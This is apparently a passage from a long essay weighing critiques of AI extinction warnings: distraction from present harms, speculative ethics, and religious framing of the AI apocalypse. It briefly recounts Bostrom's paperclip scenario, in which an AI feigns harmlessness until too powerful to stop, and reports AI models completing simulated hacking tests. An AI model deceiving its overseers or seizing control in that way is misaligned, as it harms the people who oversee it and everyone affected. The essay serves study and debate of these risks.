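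Grunewald also built a statistical model of the search data, in which interest in existential risk was associated with fewer searches about copyright and more about the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. Grunewald assumed that no hidden factor was driving several kinds of search at once, and admitted that this was unrealistic. The figures also cover just a few months, and foundations often take longer than that to change their priorities.

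Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is broader, but none of it isolates a causal effect. That would require comparing institutions that differed only in how much they had heard about extinction. For example, researchers could send randomly chosen legislators a briefing on existential risk and then count the questions they asked about bias. The existing studies and records mostly show what institutions paid attention to. They are still useful, because large-scale distraction should be at least partly visible in them.

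News coverage shows little sign that talk of extinction has crowded out present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined coverage of AI in 27 countries and found that societal risks got the most attention, followed by legal and rights-related risks, cognitive risks, unsafe content, existential risks and environmental risks. Existential risk was a "small but not entirely insignificant" part of the coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news stories with the research papers in a large database of AI risks and found that the news put more emphasis on tangible harms to society, including misinformation. Environmental damage, one of Coeckelbergh's original concerns, does get less attention than extinction, but the categories that get more coverage than either are more likely to have displaced it.

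Some campaigners who want the public to act on AI are disappointed with the extinction message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that communication about existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the story to their own lives. If they are right, the message influences the public less than its critics fear. It could still distract officials, who can reorganise an agency without a mass movement behind them.

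Legislation since 2024 does not show that one concern has replaced the other. In autumn 2025 Governor Newsom of California signed two AI bills within weeks of each other, both passed in the same legislative session. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and SB 243 requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, he removed its provisions on both bias and safety testing.

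The international AI summits are closer to a test, because catastrophe became less prominent in them. If talk of catastrophe had been keeping present harms off the agenda, those harms should have received more attention as it declined. *AI summitry growth beats safety*, a commentary from the policy research centre CEPA, describes the change. The 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park in England concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced systems. The 2024 meeting in Seoul gave more time to how countries use AI across the economy, and in Paris in 2025 governments competed to announce investments. According to the commentary, the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The text that India's Ministry of External Affairs published does have a passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", but it presents these qualities as a way to build trust and increase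 the benefits.

Present harms did not replace catastrophe on the summit agenda. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, write that sessions on solidarity and societal impact were never central to the summits and now seem "fully sidelined". They complain that the organisers in Delhi kept civil society groups out of the main discussions while the heads of technology companies attended. On their account, economic growth and national ambition have displaced both catastrophe and present harms. The summits are a weak test, because Trump's return to office and the competition for investment changed them at the same time. But they give critics of the 2023 agenda little reason to expect that less talk of extinction would by itself bring more attention to discrimination or lost jobs.

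### The British institute drops bias

The critics' strongest recent example is the British government's decision to drop bias from the focus of its AI institute. When Britain founded the institute in November 2023, the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that it would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on "the most serious risks". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that the change alarmed Michael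 Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society.

So an organisation that had covered both ends of the range gave up a present harm, bias, to concentrate on severe ones. This fits the distraction argument, but the details fit it less well. The announcement listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and the sexual abuse of children as the institute's concerns. Fraud and child abuse are present harms, and the institute gained a new team to work on crime. The government gave national security, public confidence and economic growth as its reasons. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also wrote that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves, so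 loss of control stayed in the institute's remit after bias was dropped.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists among its priorities autonomous systems, AI that manipulates or deceives people, and the effects of widespread AI use on the economy and society. Its remit therefore still includes some social harms. The government is also funding research on controlling AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2026) said that a consortium involving the institute was distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend. We could count this as a loss for research on bias only if we knew that the funders would otherwise have spent the money there.

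Fear of catastrophe may have contributed to the minister's decision to cut the British institute's work on bias, since it makes bias look minor by comparison. But a government anxious about crime and security might have made the same decision without that fear. The fear also helped create the institute, and without the alarm of 2023, Britain might not have had the institute or its work on bias.

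## Is it a mistake to do ethics about machines that do not exist yet?

Talk of AI catastrophe could waste effort even if it took no attention from bias or lost jobs. Much of it concerns machines more capable than any that exist, so the people who study them may be working on a problem that will never arise. Critics call such work speculative ethics, meaning moral reasoning about technologies that do not yet exist. They took the complaint from an earlier debate about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules.

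### From "if" to "then"

In the 2000s, enthusiasts expected nanotechnology to bring immortality, mind-reading machines and global abundance, and ethicists debated whether these things would be good for us. Nordmann (2007) argued in *If and Then* that both sides were making the same mistake, because condemning an incredible future makes it look as real as welcoming it does.

Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, found the mistake in sentences that open with a technology that might become possible and end with a consequence that demands attention now. By the time readers reach the "then", they have stopped asking how likely the "if" is. For example, it is reasonable to say that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann feared that people shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts that research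 can soon bring immortality is complicit in murder. The shortened version turns a duty we might have one day into a duty to support the research today, however unlikely it is to succeed.

Extending a trend is one way to forget the "if" in a claim about future technology. In 2002 paralysed patients could use brain signals to spell out words on a computer at 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could do so at 40. According to the minutes of one workshop, similar progress might bring the speed of natural speech by 2020. But the gains were in spelling speed, and Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentrating to communicating thoughts.

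Another way is to reverse the burden of proof. In 2006 Nick Bostrom wrote that anyone who imagined the world of 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, and that it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann took this to mean that we must take anything seriously unless we are sure it is impossible. He compared it to demanding that schools teach creationism because biologists cannot prove evolution absolutely. The comparison is harsh, since Bostrom was asking people to consider a possibility, which takes little effort. But Nordmann was right that a bare possibility does not justify devoting many resources to it.

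Besides accusing speculative ethicists of credulity, Nordmann argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource. While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes deep in patients' brains. The treatment relieved tremors and severe depression, but it also raised the prospect that someone else could control a patient's moods with a switch. Nordmann and Rip repeated the warning two years later in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009). Grunwald, who also writes on the philosophy of nanotechnology, pointed out that if they were right, much of the field's ethics was misguided.

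Nordmann also thought that questions about radically enhanced people make no sense, because we cannot imagine ourselves as something other than we are. This objection hardly applies to existential risk from AI, because people can understand what it would mean to die or to live under a permanent dictatorship without imagining having a different kind of mind.

His model of responsible foresight was the response to global warming. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, without assuming any new capabilities or scientific breakthroughs, and then looked for ways to slow it down. By this standard, people who want society to act on a danger must first provide evidence for it.

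### The case for looking ahead

Defenders of speculation replied that ethicists who wait for a technology to arrive can no longer guide the scientists who develop it. They also argued that any rule strict enough to exclude far-fetched scenarios would exclude some of the most important work in ethics. In their view, whether a question is speculative matters little compared with how much is at stake, and an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough.

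*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculation can also bring out neglected values, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and let people ask questions they otherwise would not.

Biased algorithms are a good test of these claims because they are now the standard example of a present harm. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) argues that they have done less damage than someone who knew the research literature might have feared. He credits researchers who showed early on how careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, proposed remedies and campaigned against systems that nobody could fix. If he is right, some of the ethicists' best work on bias was about harms that had not yet happened. Lazar does not measure how much harm the warnings prevented, and companies might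 have avoided some of it for other reasons. Still, it would have been odd to ask those researchers to wait until more people had been harmed.

Lazar thinks looking ahead is most useful when a technology is advancing quickly, discoveries could soon reach the public, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can act in advance to influence them. He thinks AI meets all four conditions. Ethicists could do little about human cloning except advise on whether to permit it, whereas the designers of an AI system can change how it behaves.

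He accepts part of the case against speculation. He complains that much of the theory of existential risk tries to deduce what a technology will do from the technology alone, ignoring the society that receives it. He proposes that ethicists stay within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that we can understand reasonably well from today's AI and institutions. Within it, they should look for particular hazards and opportunities and avoid predicting how everything will turn out. For example, an ethicist might say that AI agents, which carry out complex tasks without direct supervision, would give more power to the companies whose platforms they run on. A government could try to counteract that effect.

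Coeckelbergh's position lies between these two. He considers reflection on science fiction valuable. Nordmann agrees up to a point, because he thinks philosophers can learn from improbable scenarios as long as they do not believe them. For example, someone can learn about marriage by asking what immortality would do to it, without expecting anyone to live forever. But Nordmann objects that the imagined futures are not credible, whereas Coeckelbergh grants in his title that AI "may end our world" and objects to the priority such scenarios are given. Evidence that powerful AI is close would therefore weaken Nordmann's argument directly, but would weaken Coeckelbergh's only by making it harder to rank the scenarios below everything else.

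### The charge against AI

Some critics of the extinction warnings have tested them with a theory from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. On this theory, someone who wants to reach an honest understanding with others has to say what is true, mean it, and respect norms that the audience can accept. A speaker who fails to do any of these may be acting strategically, trying to get something from listeners by means other than a better argument. The critics examined selected public statements about superintelligence and concluded that the warnings fail all three tests.

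They argue on philosophical grounds that the warnings are false. In their view, intelligence belongs to a living person who shares a world with others, and engineers cannot reproduce it by copying what the brain does. They therefore consider the idea of a superintelligent machine confused, and think AI could threaten humanity only as a bomb does, when people use it. They also doubt the sincerity of those who give the warnings, because technology executives gain from making their products sound powerful, but they concede that some people believe the warnings. They argue too that the warnings depend on Western ideas about individual freedom and on a controversial moral theory that gives great weight to the far future.

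Only the first of these criticisms bears on whether the machines could exist, and it does not refute the argument about loss of control, which assumes only a system that plans well and pursues a goal effectively. Even if no computer ever understands anything as a person does, a chess program can still beat every human player, and a program that seized control of a power grid would cause a blackout whether or not it understood electricity.

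In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Grba makes the charge more polemically, describing speculation about AI as "brimming with unfounded assertions". He thinks science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not forecasts. He also objects to Bostrom that a program built to pursue a fixed goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom's argument depends only on instrumental convergence, under which power is a means to almost any goal.

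Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the academic literature more systematically. On 27 September 2024, they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly publications, for work on AI and existential risk and found 233 results. Removing duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They examined how the papers defined AI and its risks, and how they treated time, probability, and the social and material conditions that advanced AI would need.

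Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people, often through games and benchmarks, as though the two were rivals. Many also connected loss of control with consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, and some simply assumed that machines would acquire these. Estimates of dates and probabilities were very common. One paper put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5 per cent, while another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think that such numbers make guesses look precise and their authors sound like experts on the future.

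Their most striking finding is that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, data centres, investment or politics on which advanced AI would depend. The papers treated AI as an agent whose abilities simply keep growing. Bareis and colleagues apply Nordmann's idea of speculative ethics to such scenarios. Borrowing a phrase from D. C. Brock, they conclude that AI catastrophes look more like "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have instead of today's, than like futures that policymakers must prioritise.

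This conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. A paper that ignores the supply of chips has a gap in its argument, but the gap does not show that the supply will run out. Showing that a catastrophe is implausible requires identifying an obstacle and explaining why it would hold. The philosopher David Thorstad attempts this in one of the 81 papers. He argues that chips become harder to make as they get denser and that research yields less as the easy discoveries run out, so AI is unlikely to improve itself at an explosive rate. That is a serious objection to the intelligence explosion, but a system could become dangerous through slower progress.

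The review also reports its findings in words such as "many" and "considerable proportion" without counting the papers behind each one. It leaves out the books, blogs and reports where much of the debate takes place, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases miss some views in the field. The criticism of papers that rely on machine consciousness is fair, but it does not apply to arguments made without reference to consciousness.

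### How remote is powerful AI?

Much of the charge's appeal came from the belief that powerful AI was far away. In 2007 Nordmann called human-level AI within 50 years "something that remains incredible". Coeckelbergh, discussing his 2020 book, still called the scenarios far-future. Lazar recalls that even in mid-2022 people commonly described AI as a patchwork of narrow skills, each of which could fail if the task changed slightly. A program might beat anyone at chess but need to play millions of games against itself to learn a different game.

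Language models changed this, and Lazar gives two reasons why someone could once plausibly argue that they would reach a limit. A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. Early models used the same amount of computation on every piece, whether it was the word "the" or the decisive step in a proof. They also built on whatever they had already written, so once they made a mistake, they tended to continue from it. Developers then trained "reasoning" models to work through a problem at length before answering. These models can use more computation on the hard parts, and they can go back and try a different approach. Lazar concludes only that the two reasons for expecting progress to stop have become much weaker, not that progress will continue without limit.

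Tests of hacking ability show the change more concretely. Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. It estimated that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps per attempt. It also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on separate expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025. Bareis and colleagues had ended their literature search about seven months before April 2025.

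Later models did better. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, compared with 14 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard challenges, Astra's success rate was 39 per cent and Sol's was 17 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". On separate tests that require a model to plan and carry out a whole attack and recover from its own mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent.

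These results come close to meeting the standard that Nordmann took from global warming, at least for misuse. The trend has been measured, and worrying about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or power grids does not require assuming a scientific breakthrough. The results are weaker evidence about superintelligence. Nordmann's point about the spelling device still has some force here, because a system can become much better at hacking without becoming better than people at nearly everything, and none of these tests measured whether a model would resist correction. But planning, persistence and recovery from error are among the abilities a system would need to escape human control, and they are improving.

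Nordmann made an exception for reasonable extrapolations, and said that one way to recognise them is to check whether they underlie research that someone is currently funding. Superintelligence now passes that check, since some AI companies say they are trying to build it. But Nordmann wanted ethicists to question the vision behind such research, asking why we should accept its promise and what it implies about how we live now. He would not have concluded that they should start planning for life after superintelligence arrives.

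Lazar recommends something similar as a cautious way to begin. He notes that a company might build a superintelligence that is perfectly safe and still leaves citizens with no control over their collective life. A company that aims to build such a system without considering how people could govern it democratically therefore already puts their freedom at risk. This concern about a machine that does not exist yet is also a concern about corporate power, which was on Coeckelbergh's list in 2014.

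### AI as a normal technology

Someone can accept all the test results and still deny that AI will transform society quickly. *AI as a Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, defends this position. As Lazar reports, they point out that advances in research often take a long time to become products and services. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system still has to train its staff, change its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. If most of the economy works like this, society will have time to find and correct problems, and ethicists will have less need to guess at them in advance.

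Lazar replies that AI can spread faster than earlier technologies because the computers it runs on are already in place. Google's method of ranking web pages took about five years to go from doctoral research to hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, new research on predicting what people would click could reach 700 million Facebook users within months. A company can now deliver a new model to its customers in a software update.

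This shows that access to a new tool can spread quickly, which is different from people reorganising their work around it. A bank may receive an update overnight and then take years to let the system approve loans. Reliability is another obstacle, because an employer can do little with a system that completes a job three times in ten. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case on ordinary economic uses of AI.

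Their case is weaker for attacks. A criminal does not need to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator, and can try again after a failure. If each attempt independently had a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 97 per cent. Defenders might notice the early failures and block later attempts, and they can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that attackers will adopt AI as slowly as hospitals do.

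### Coeckelbergh's list under the same test

Coeckelbergh's own concerns need evidence too. Some described what was already happening in 2014, when technology companies collected personal data on a vast scale and many employees could not escape their e-mail. Others were closer to prophecy, such as his worry that if machines did most of the work, a leisured class would sink into mindless consumption. Nordmann criticised this if-then form of argument, and machines do not yet do most of the work in any society.

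Warnings about what familiar technology will do to democracy have also sometimes gone beyond the evidence. Lazar recalls predictions that the internet would trap people in echo chambers, that targeted advertising would turn them into puppets, and that synthetic text and images would destroy democratic institutions. The truth about echo chambers proved more complicated, and research found that targeted advertising has modest effects at most. An analysis of the many elections of 2024 did not support the fears about synthetic content.

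The concern about corporate power has held up better than most of the others on the list. Lazar observes that every sector of society depends on computer systems whose owners conduct or finance the most advanced AI research, and OpenAI alone had 400 million active users by early 2025. If people come to rely on AI agents to shop, search and communicate for them, the companies that control the agents will gain further influence. This is a forecast, but it would not require a technical breakthrough.

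Job loss is harder to separate from the scenarios that Coeckelbergh wanted to move away from. A model that can complete a cyberattack that would take experts 20 hours may also be able to do some of security experts' legitimate work, so the same progress makes both loss of control and the loss of skilled jobs less hypothetical. Slow adoption would delay mass unemployment as well as some of the routes to catastrophe, so critics who cite it to dismiss talk of superintelligence cannot also treat the end of work as an emergency.

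## Is the AI apocalypse a religious story, and does that count against it?

Coeckelbergh thinks religion partly explains why so many people describe the future of AI in terms of salvation and doom. The West had stories about rebellious creations and the end of the world long before it had computers, and in his view those stories still shape how people think about machines. He may be right about where the fear came from, but it is less clear that its origin gives anyone a reason to worry less.

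### Monsters, souls and the end of history

The second chapter of Coeckelbergh's *AI Ethics* (2020) is titled "Superintelligence, Monsters, and the AI Apocalypse". Santoni de Sio (2021), in *Mark Coeckelbergh, AI Ethics, Mit Press, 2021*, writes that the book sets the fear of superintelligence beside two older stories about creations that escape control: Frankenstein and the Golem, a clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend. Hopes for superintelligence also have precedents, such as the wish of Gilgamesh, the hero of an ancient Mesopotamian epic, to live forever. Plato hoped to reach a purer reality than the one we see, as did the Gnostics, members of ancient religious movements who thought the material world was a dark place to escape.

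Coeckelbergh sees the distance between the maker and the creature in the Frankenstein story as religious. In a passage that *Excerpts from Coeckelbergh on Ai Ethics* reproduces, he explains that Jews and Christians traditionally think of God as standing above his creation. Frankenstein-like stories about AI put a similar gap between people and their machines, and offer little hope of closing it.

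Coeckelbergh (2015), in *How ‚Secular‘ and ‚Modern‘ are our Technological Practices and Culture?*, had already traced three habits of thought from Judaism and Christianity into modern technology:

- **Creation.** The world consists of a creator and created things, and modern people have taken God's place as creators. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children".
- **Escape from the body.** Transhumanists who hope to upload their minds to a computer want the eternal life that popular Christianity has always promised.
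- **An end to history.** Time runs in a line from a beginning to an end, with radical breaks on the way. The "Singularity", a hypothetical moment when machine intelligence takes off and nobody can predict what follows, is such a break.

Coeckelbergh calls these habits "conditions of possibility". Uploading a mind might seem bizarre if people in our culture had not believed for centuries that the soul can be separated from the body.

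In *Artificial Religion* (2026), Coeckelbergh describes such patterns as a cultural "grammar". Speakers follow the grammar of their language without noticing it, and an engineer who has never opened a Bible may likewise sort the possible futures of AI into heaven and hell. He adds that some of the longings behind AI are universal and help explain why we think we need it. He also connects the grammar to power, presumably because it is harder to question a company when its product seems inevitable.

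In *Myth, Angst, and AI*, Coeckelbergh (2025) argues that cultures use myths to make sense of technology, and that it is difficult to think about AI without falling back on myths of creation. He does not expect people to give up such stories. His remedy is to study the myths and work on them.

*AI Ethics* ends with the philosopher Hannah Arendt's warning that scientific and technological dreams can estrange people from the human condition. Coeckelbergh thinks AI can help with human problems as long as it does not become an "alienation machine" for leaving the Earth and denying that we are vulnerable creatures with bodies. This objection applies better to the hopes for AI than to the fears, since someone who warns that AI could kill everyone is hardly denying that people are vulnerable. In the same chapter, Coeckelbergh asks whether anyone should bother much with AI ethics while war, poverty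 and climate change remain unsolved, which applies the distraction argument to AI ethics itself.

### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Coeckelbergh's 2015 essay draws on Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who studied popular books on robots by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three main elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. The writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected God to give people purified bodies to live in it. Geraci found all three elements in the books by Moravec and Kurzweil.

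*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) gives a fuller version, adding a division of reality into mind and body and a history that ends in two stages. In Christian tradition, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the creation of a New Jerusalem. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's accounts, technology first produces a paradise on Earth and then replaces biological life altogether. Machines overtake human intelligence, people keep up by moving their minds into machines, and the new society spreads across the universe in what Moravec calls a "Mind Fire".

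The Mind Fire fits the pattern well, which is unsurprising, since Geraci derived the pattern partly from Moravec. A harder test is Bostrom's scenario, often used by people who fear extinction, of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI becomes far more intelligent than people, pretends to be harmless until it is too powerful to stop, and then uses up everything on Earth, including us, to make more paperclips.

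| Element | Religious apocalypse | Mind Fire | Paperclip scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | This world and the heavenly one | Body and mind | None needed |
| Alienation | Believers long for a better world | Brains learn slowly and die | None needed |
| New world | God's kingdom | A universe of thinking machines | A planet of paperclips |
| Fate of people | Purified bodies | Uploaded minds | Death |
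| Two stages | Earthly reign, then New Jerusalem | Earthly paradise, then the end of biology | Useful machine, then destruction |

The paperclip scenario has an all-powerful being and a sudden end, but it lacks the perfected world that is supposed to follow. In a book extract in ThePrint, Geraci calls Hollywood films about pure destruction "eschatological", meaning they are about the end of the world, but not truly apocalyptic, because no better world begins. By that definition, the paperclip scenario is not apocalyptic either.

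The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan makes a related distinction between apocalypse and human extinction. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, since the good finally get what they deserve. Moynihan explains in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* that extinction ends that order, because the universe goes on without anyone in it who cares about right and wrong. He argued in a 2020 book that this makes the idea of extinction distinctly modern.

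Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, matches the religious and AI stories more closely by using six stages. The religious story starts with a corrupt world, followed by a prophecy, a time of trials, near destruction, a saviour's intervention and utopia. In the AI version, our bodies are flawed, technologists promise to free us from them, and people lose their jobs. A superintelligence with the wrong goals then threatens humanity, a brilliant researcher works out how to give it the right ones, and an age of abundance follows.

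But this combines two alternative forecasts into one story. People who warn about superintelligence usually expect abundance if researchers manage to give it the right goals, and extinction if they fail. In the Book of Revelation, the disaster and the paradise both happen, and the first leads to the second. Thelot writes that in both narratives the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary" for paradise, which is wrong about the warnings. A believer may welcome the time of trials as a sign that the kingdom is near, but someone who fears the paperclip machine has good reason to stop anyone from building it.

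The same person can still hold both the fear and the religious-sounding hope. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on extinction from AI, also has ambitions for humanity that include "perfect health" and "immortality", according to *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026). Geraci's structure fits such hopes better than it fits the danger.

### The genetic fallacy

Thelot infers from the similarities that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". This is the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. Moynihan notes that opponents of the climate movement call its scientists fanatics in much the same way. Tide gauges can show whether the seas are rising, even though the story of Noah may well make rising seas more frightening.

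If religious origins discredited a claim, they would also discredit much of physics. Coeckelbergh himself argues in his essay that the Judeo-Christian idea of linear time helped make modern science possible, and he cites research showing that Descartes, Newton and Leibniz transformed theological ideas without abandoning them.

A warning's resemblance to an old story counts against it only if false warnings are more likely than true ones to have that resemblance. Coeckelbergh's theory gives us reason to doubt that they are. If religious patterns shape nearly all Western thinking about machines, a Western writer who had discovered a real danger would probably describe it in those patterns too. The more widespread the patterns are, the less finding them in a particular warning helps us judge whether it is true.

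Coeckelbergh mostly avoids the fallacy. In the 2015 essay, he says he is concerned with understanding and interpretation, not with "facts and explanation". According to Santoni de Sio, he sets superintelligence aside in *AI Ethics* because nothing like general AI seemed close, though he also objects that the fears are not very original. That objection does not show that the fears are wrong.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi comes closer to the fallacy in *Ultraintelligent Machines*. He compares the future of AI to a dark room in an unknown building, where some people panic about monsters when they could turn on the light and avoid the furniture. He adds that the fear of ogres such as the Golem is as old as human memory. The comparison persuades because we already know that there are no monsters in dark rooms, but the two sides disagree about whether AI poses a comparable danger. Many of the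 people who are worried would say that they, too, are trying to find out what the dangers are.

Failed prophecies provide a better argument. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. A track record is legitimate evidence, and this one shows that sincere people readily predict the end of the world, so their confidence is weak evidence that they are right. But the list could not include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. The argument about loss of control also has premises that anyone can examine, unlike most of the prophecies, which relied on scripture or revelation.

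### When the origin of a belief matters

Sometimes it is reasonable to trust a belief less after learning where it came from. Suppose a man thinks his neighbour is a thief, then realises he got the idea from a dream. The neighbour might still be a thief, but the man no longer has any reason to think so. If he had also seen the neighbour climbing out of a window with a television, he would still have a reason to believe it, even though the idea first came from a dream.

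Warnings about AI rest partly on arguments and partly on intuition. Instrumental convergence is part of an argument that does not use the Golem story as a premise, so someone who rejects the argument has to say what is wrong with it. But if a person feels, without any calculation, that the chance of catastrophe is about one in five, that number might depend on how easily they can picture the end of the world, which a lifetime of stories makes easier. The religious history is therefore a better reason to distrust unexplained probabilities than to distrust the arguments. It is also a reason to distrust a gut feeling that the whole subject is science fiction, since that feeling may come from the stories too.

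German philosophers had a similar dispute about the idea of progress. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that modern faith in progress was Christian belief about the end of history in disguise, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied that people began to believe in progress because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. In his account, they gradually came to think that they made their own history, and could point to accumulating discoveries and inventions. But Christianity had taught them to expect an explanation of what history as a whole was for, and they also looked for that in the idea of progress, which could not provide it.

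Moynihan, who tells this story, thinks something similar may be happening to the idea of existential risk. The claim that AI could kill everyone does not depend on religion, but the grander claim that humanity has a duty to fill the universe with minds looks more like a replacement for the old belief that God made the universe as full as possible. He admits he overreached in this way at the end of his 2020 book. He is a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he is criticising his own field. He still considers the risks from AI very real.

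### What the story hides

Coeckelbergh's argument is more promising as a claim about attention. A familiar story can make some outcomes seem vivid or inevitable and leave others hard to imagine, even if its familiarity doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

A sense of inevitability is easy to find in the academic literature. Bareis and colleagues quote one paper that divides the future into the time before machines become self-conscious and the time after. Another stipulates that an AI will develop motives of its own as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Coeckelbergh compares this kind of break to the division of history into the years before and after Christ. Someone who believes that such a moment is coming will naturally ask when, and take less interest in the decisions that would lead to it or prevent it.

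This would explain why the papers in their review contain so many dates and so little about investment or politics. But it may also be that many of the authors know more about computer science or moral philosophy than about supply chains. To test which explanation is right, researchers could give two groups of readers the same argument about loss of control, one version with monsters and final days and the other in plain technical language. If readers of the first version thought catastrophe more inevitable and could name fewer ways to prevent it, that would support Coeckelbergh.

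When people judge risks by how well they fit a dramatic story, slow changes are the easiest to overlook. A government might let software decide more and more benefit claims, until no official understands the rules well enough to overrule it. This process has no villain and no single day on which things go wrong. Yet if it spread through every institution, humans could permanently lose their freedom, which would be an existential catastrophe. The apocalyptic pattern can therefore hide some existential risks as well as present harms, so people who worry about extinction also have reason to be wary of it.

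The pattern also affects whom people expect to solve the problem. In Thelot's six stages the saviour is a technologist, which leaves voters and legislators little to do but wait. Thelot also asks who would be saved, since uploading a mind or leaving the planet would be open mainly to people who could pay. Another critic, Syed Mustafa Ali, objects that Geraci's analysis of Apocalyptic AI leaves out race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson included his essay in their symposium and praised it. If Ali is right, scholars who look for religious patterns can also overlook important issues.

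But old stories do not always distract us from the powerful. Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and in 1964 he published *God and Golem, Inc.* According to Arc's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, he used the Golem to warn against the sins of unleashing nuclear war and using automation for personal profit. Wiener was using a monster to draw attention to people who profit from automation, a danger that Coeckelbergh thinks stories about monsters make us forget.

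### Has AI become a religion?

Some scholars go further than Coeckelbergh and say AI is becoming a religion. Prohl (2026), in *AI and Religion*, argues that it already has, and calls the result "Artificial Religion", though she means something different from Coeckelbergh's book title. She defines religion as a cultural practice that makes unverifiable assumptions seem plausible with the help of objects and rituals. Chatbots fit this definition, since millions of people carry one in their pocket, ask it what to do with their lives and receive a personal answer within seconds. Users come to treat it as all-knowing and always present, as believers treat a god.

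Peter G. Kirchschlaeger, a professor in Lucerne, argues against calling faith in an all-knowing superintelligence a religion. In the University of Lucerne's *Belief in the Sacred Super AI* (2026), he says it lacks essential elements of one, above all the possibility of a personal relationship with the divine.

Prohl's definition of religion is so broad that it might include a football supporter who wears a lucky shirt to every match, while Kirchschlaeger's might exclude forms of Buddhism that have no personal god. Kirchschlaeger has the better case about the extinction scenarios, because people who fear a paperclip-making AI don't hope for a relationship with it. Prohl's evidence is mostly about people who trust chatbots too much, a present harm that also worries Coeckelbergh.

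People who work on AI often dislike the comparison to religion, mainly because it sounds like calling their belief stupid. Beth Singler, who studies religion and technology at the University of Zurich, told Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion* that many of them regard prayer and ritual as irrational leftovers from an earlier stage of civilisation. Coeckelbergh's argument does not depend on calling the belief a religion, because people can inherit a way of telling stories from a religion without belonging to one.

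## Is the danger the machines or the people who build them?

In an aside in his 2014 essay, Coeckelbergh asked of large corporations, "Will they take over, if anything?" He implied that someone afraid of losing control to a machine should look first at the companies that already have so much control. Other writers have taken this further. Some argue that people are responsible for whatever AI does, so human conduct is what needs fixing. Others argue that technology companies benefit when the public fears machines, and that this is a reason to distrust the warnings.

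### Floridi on human responsibility

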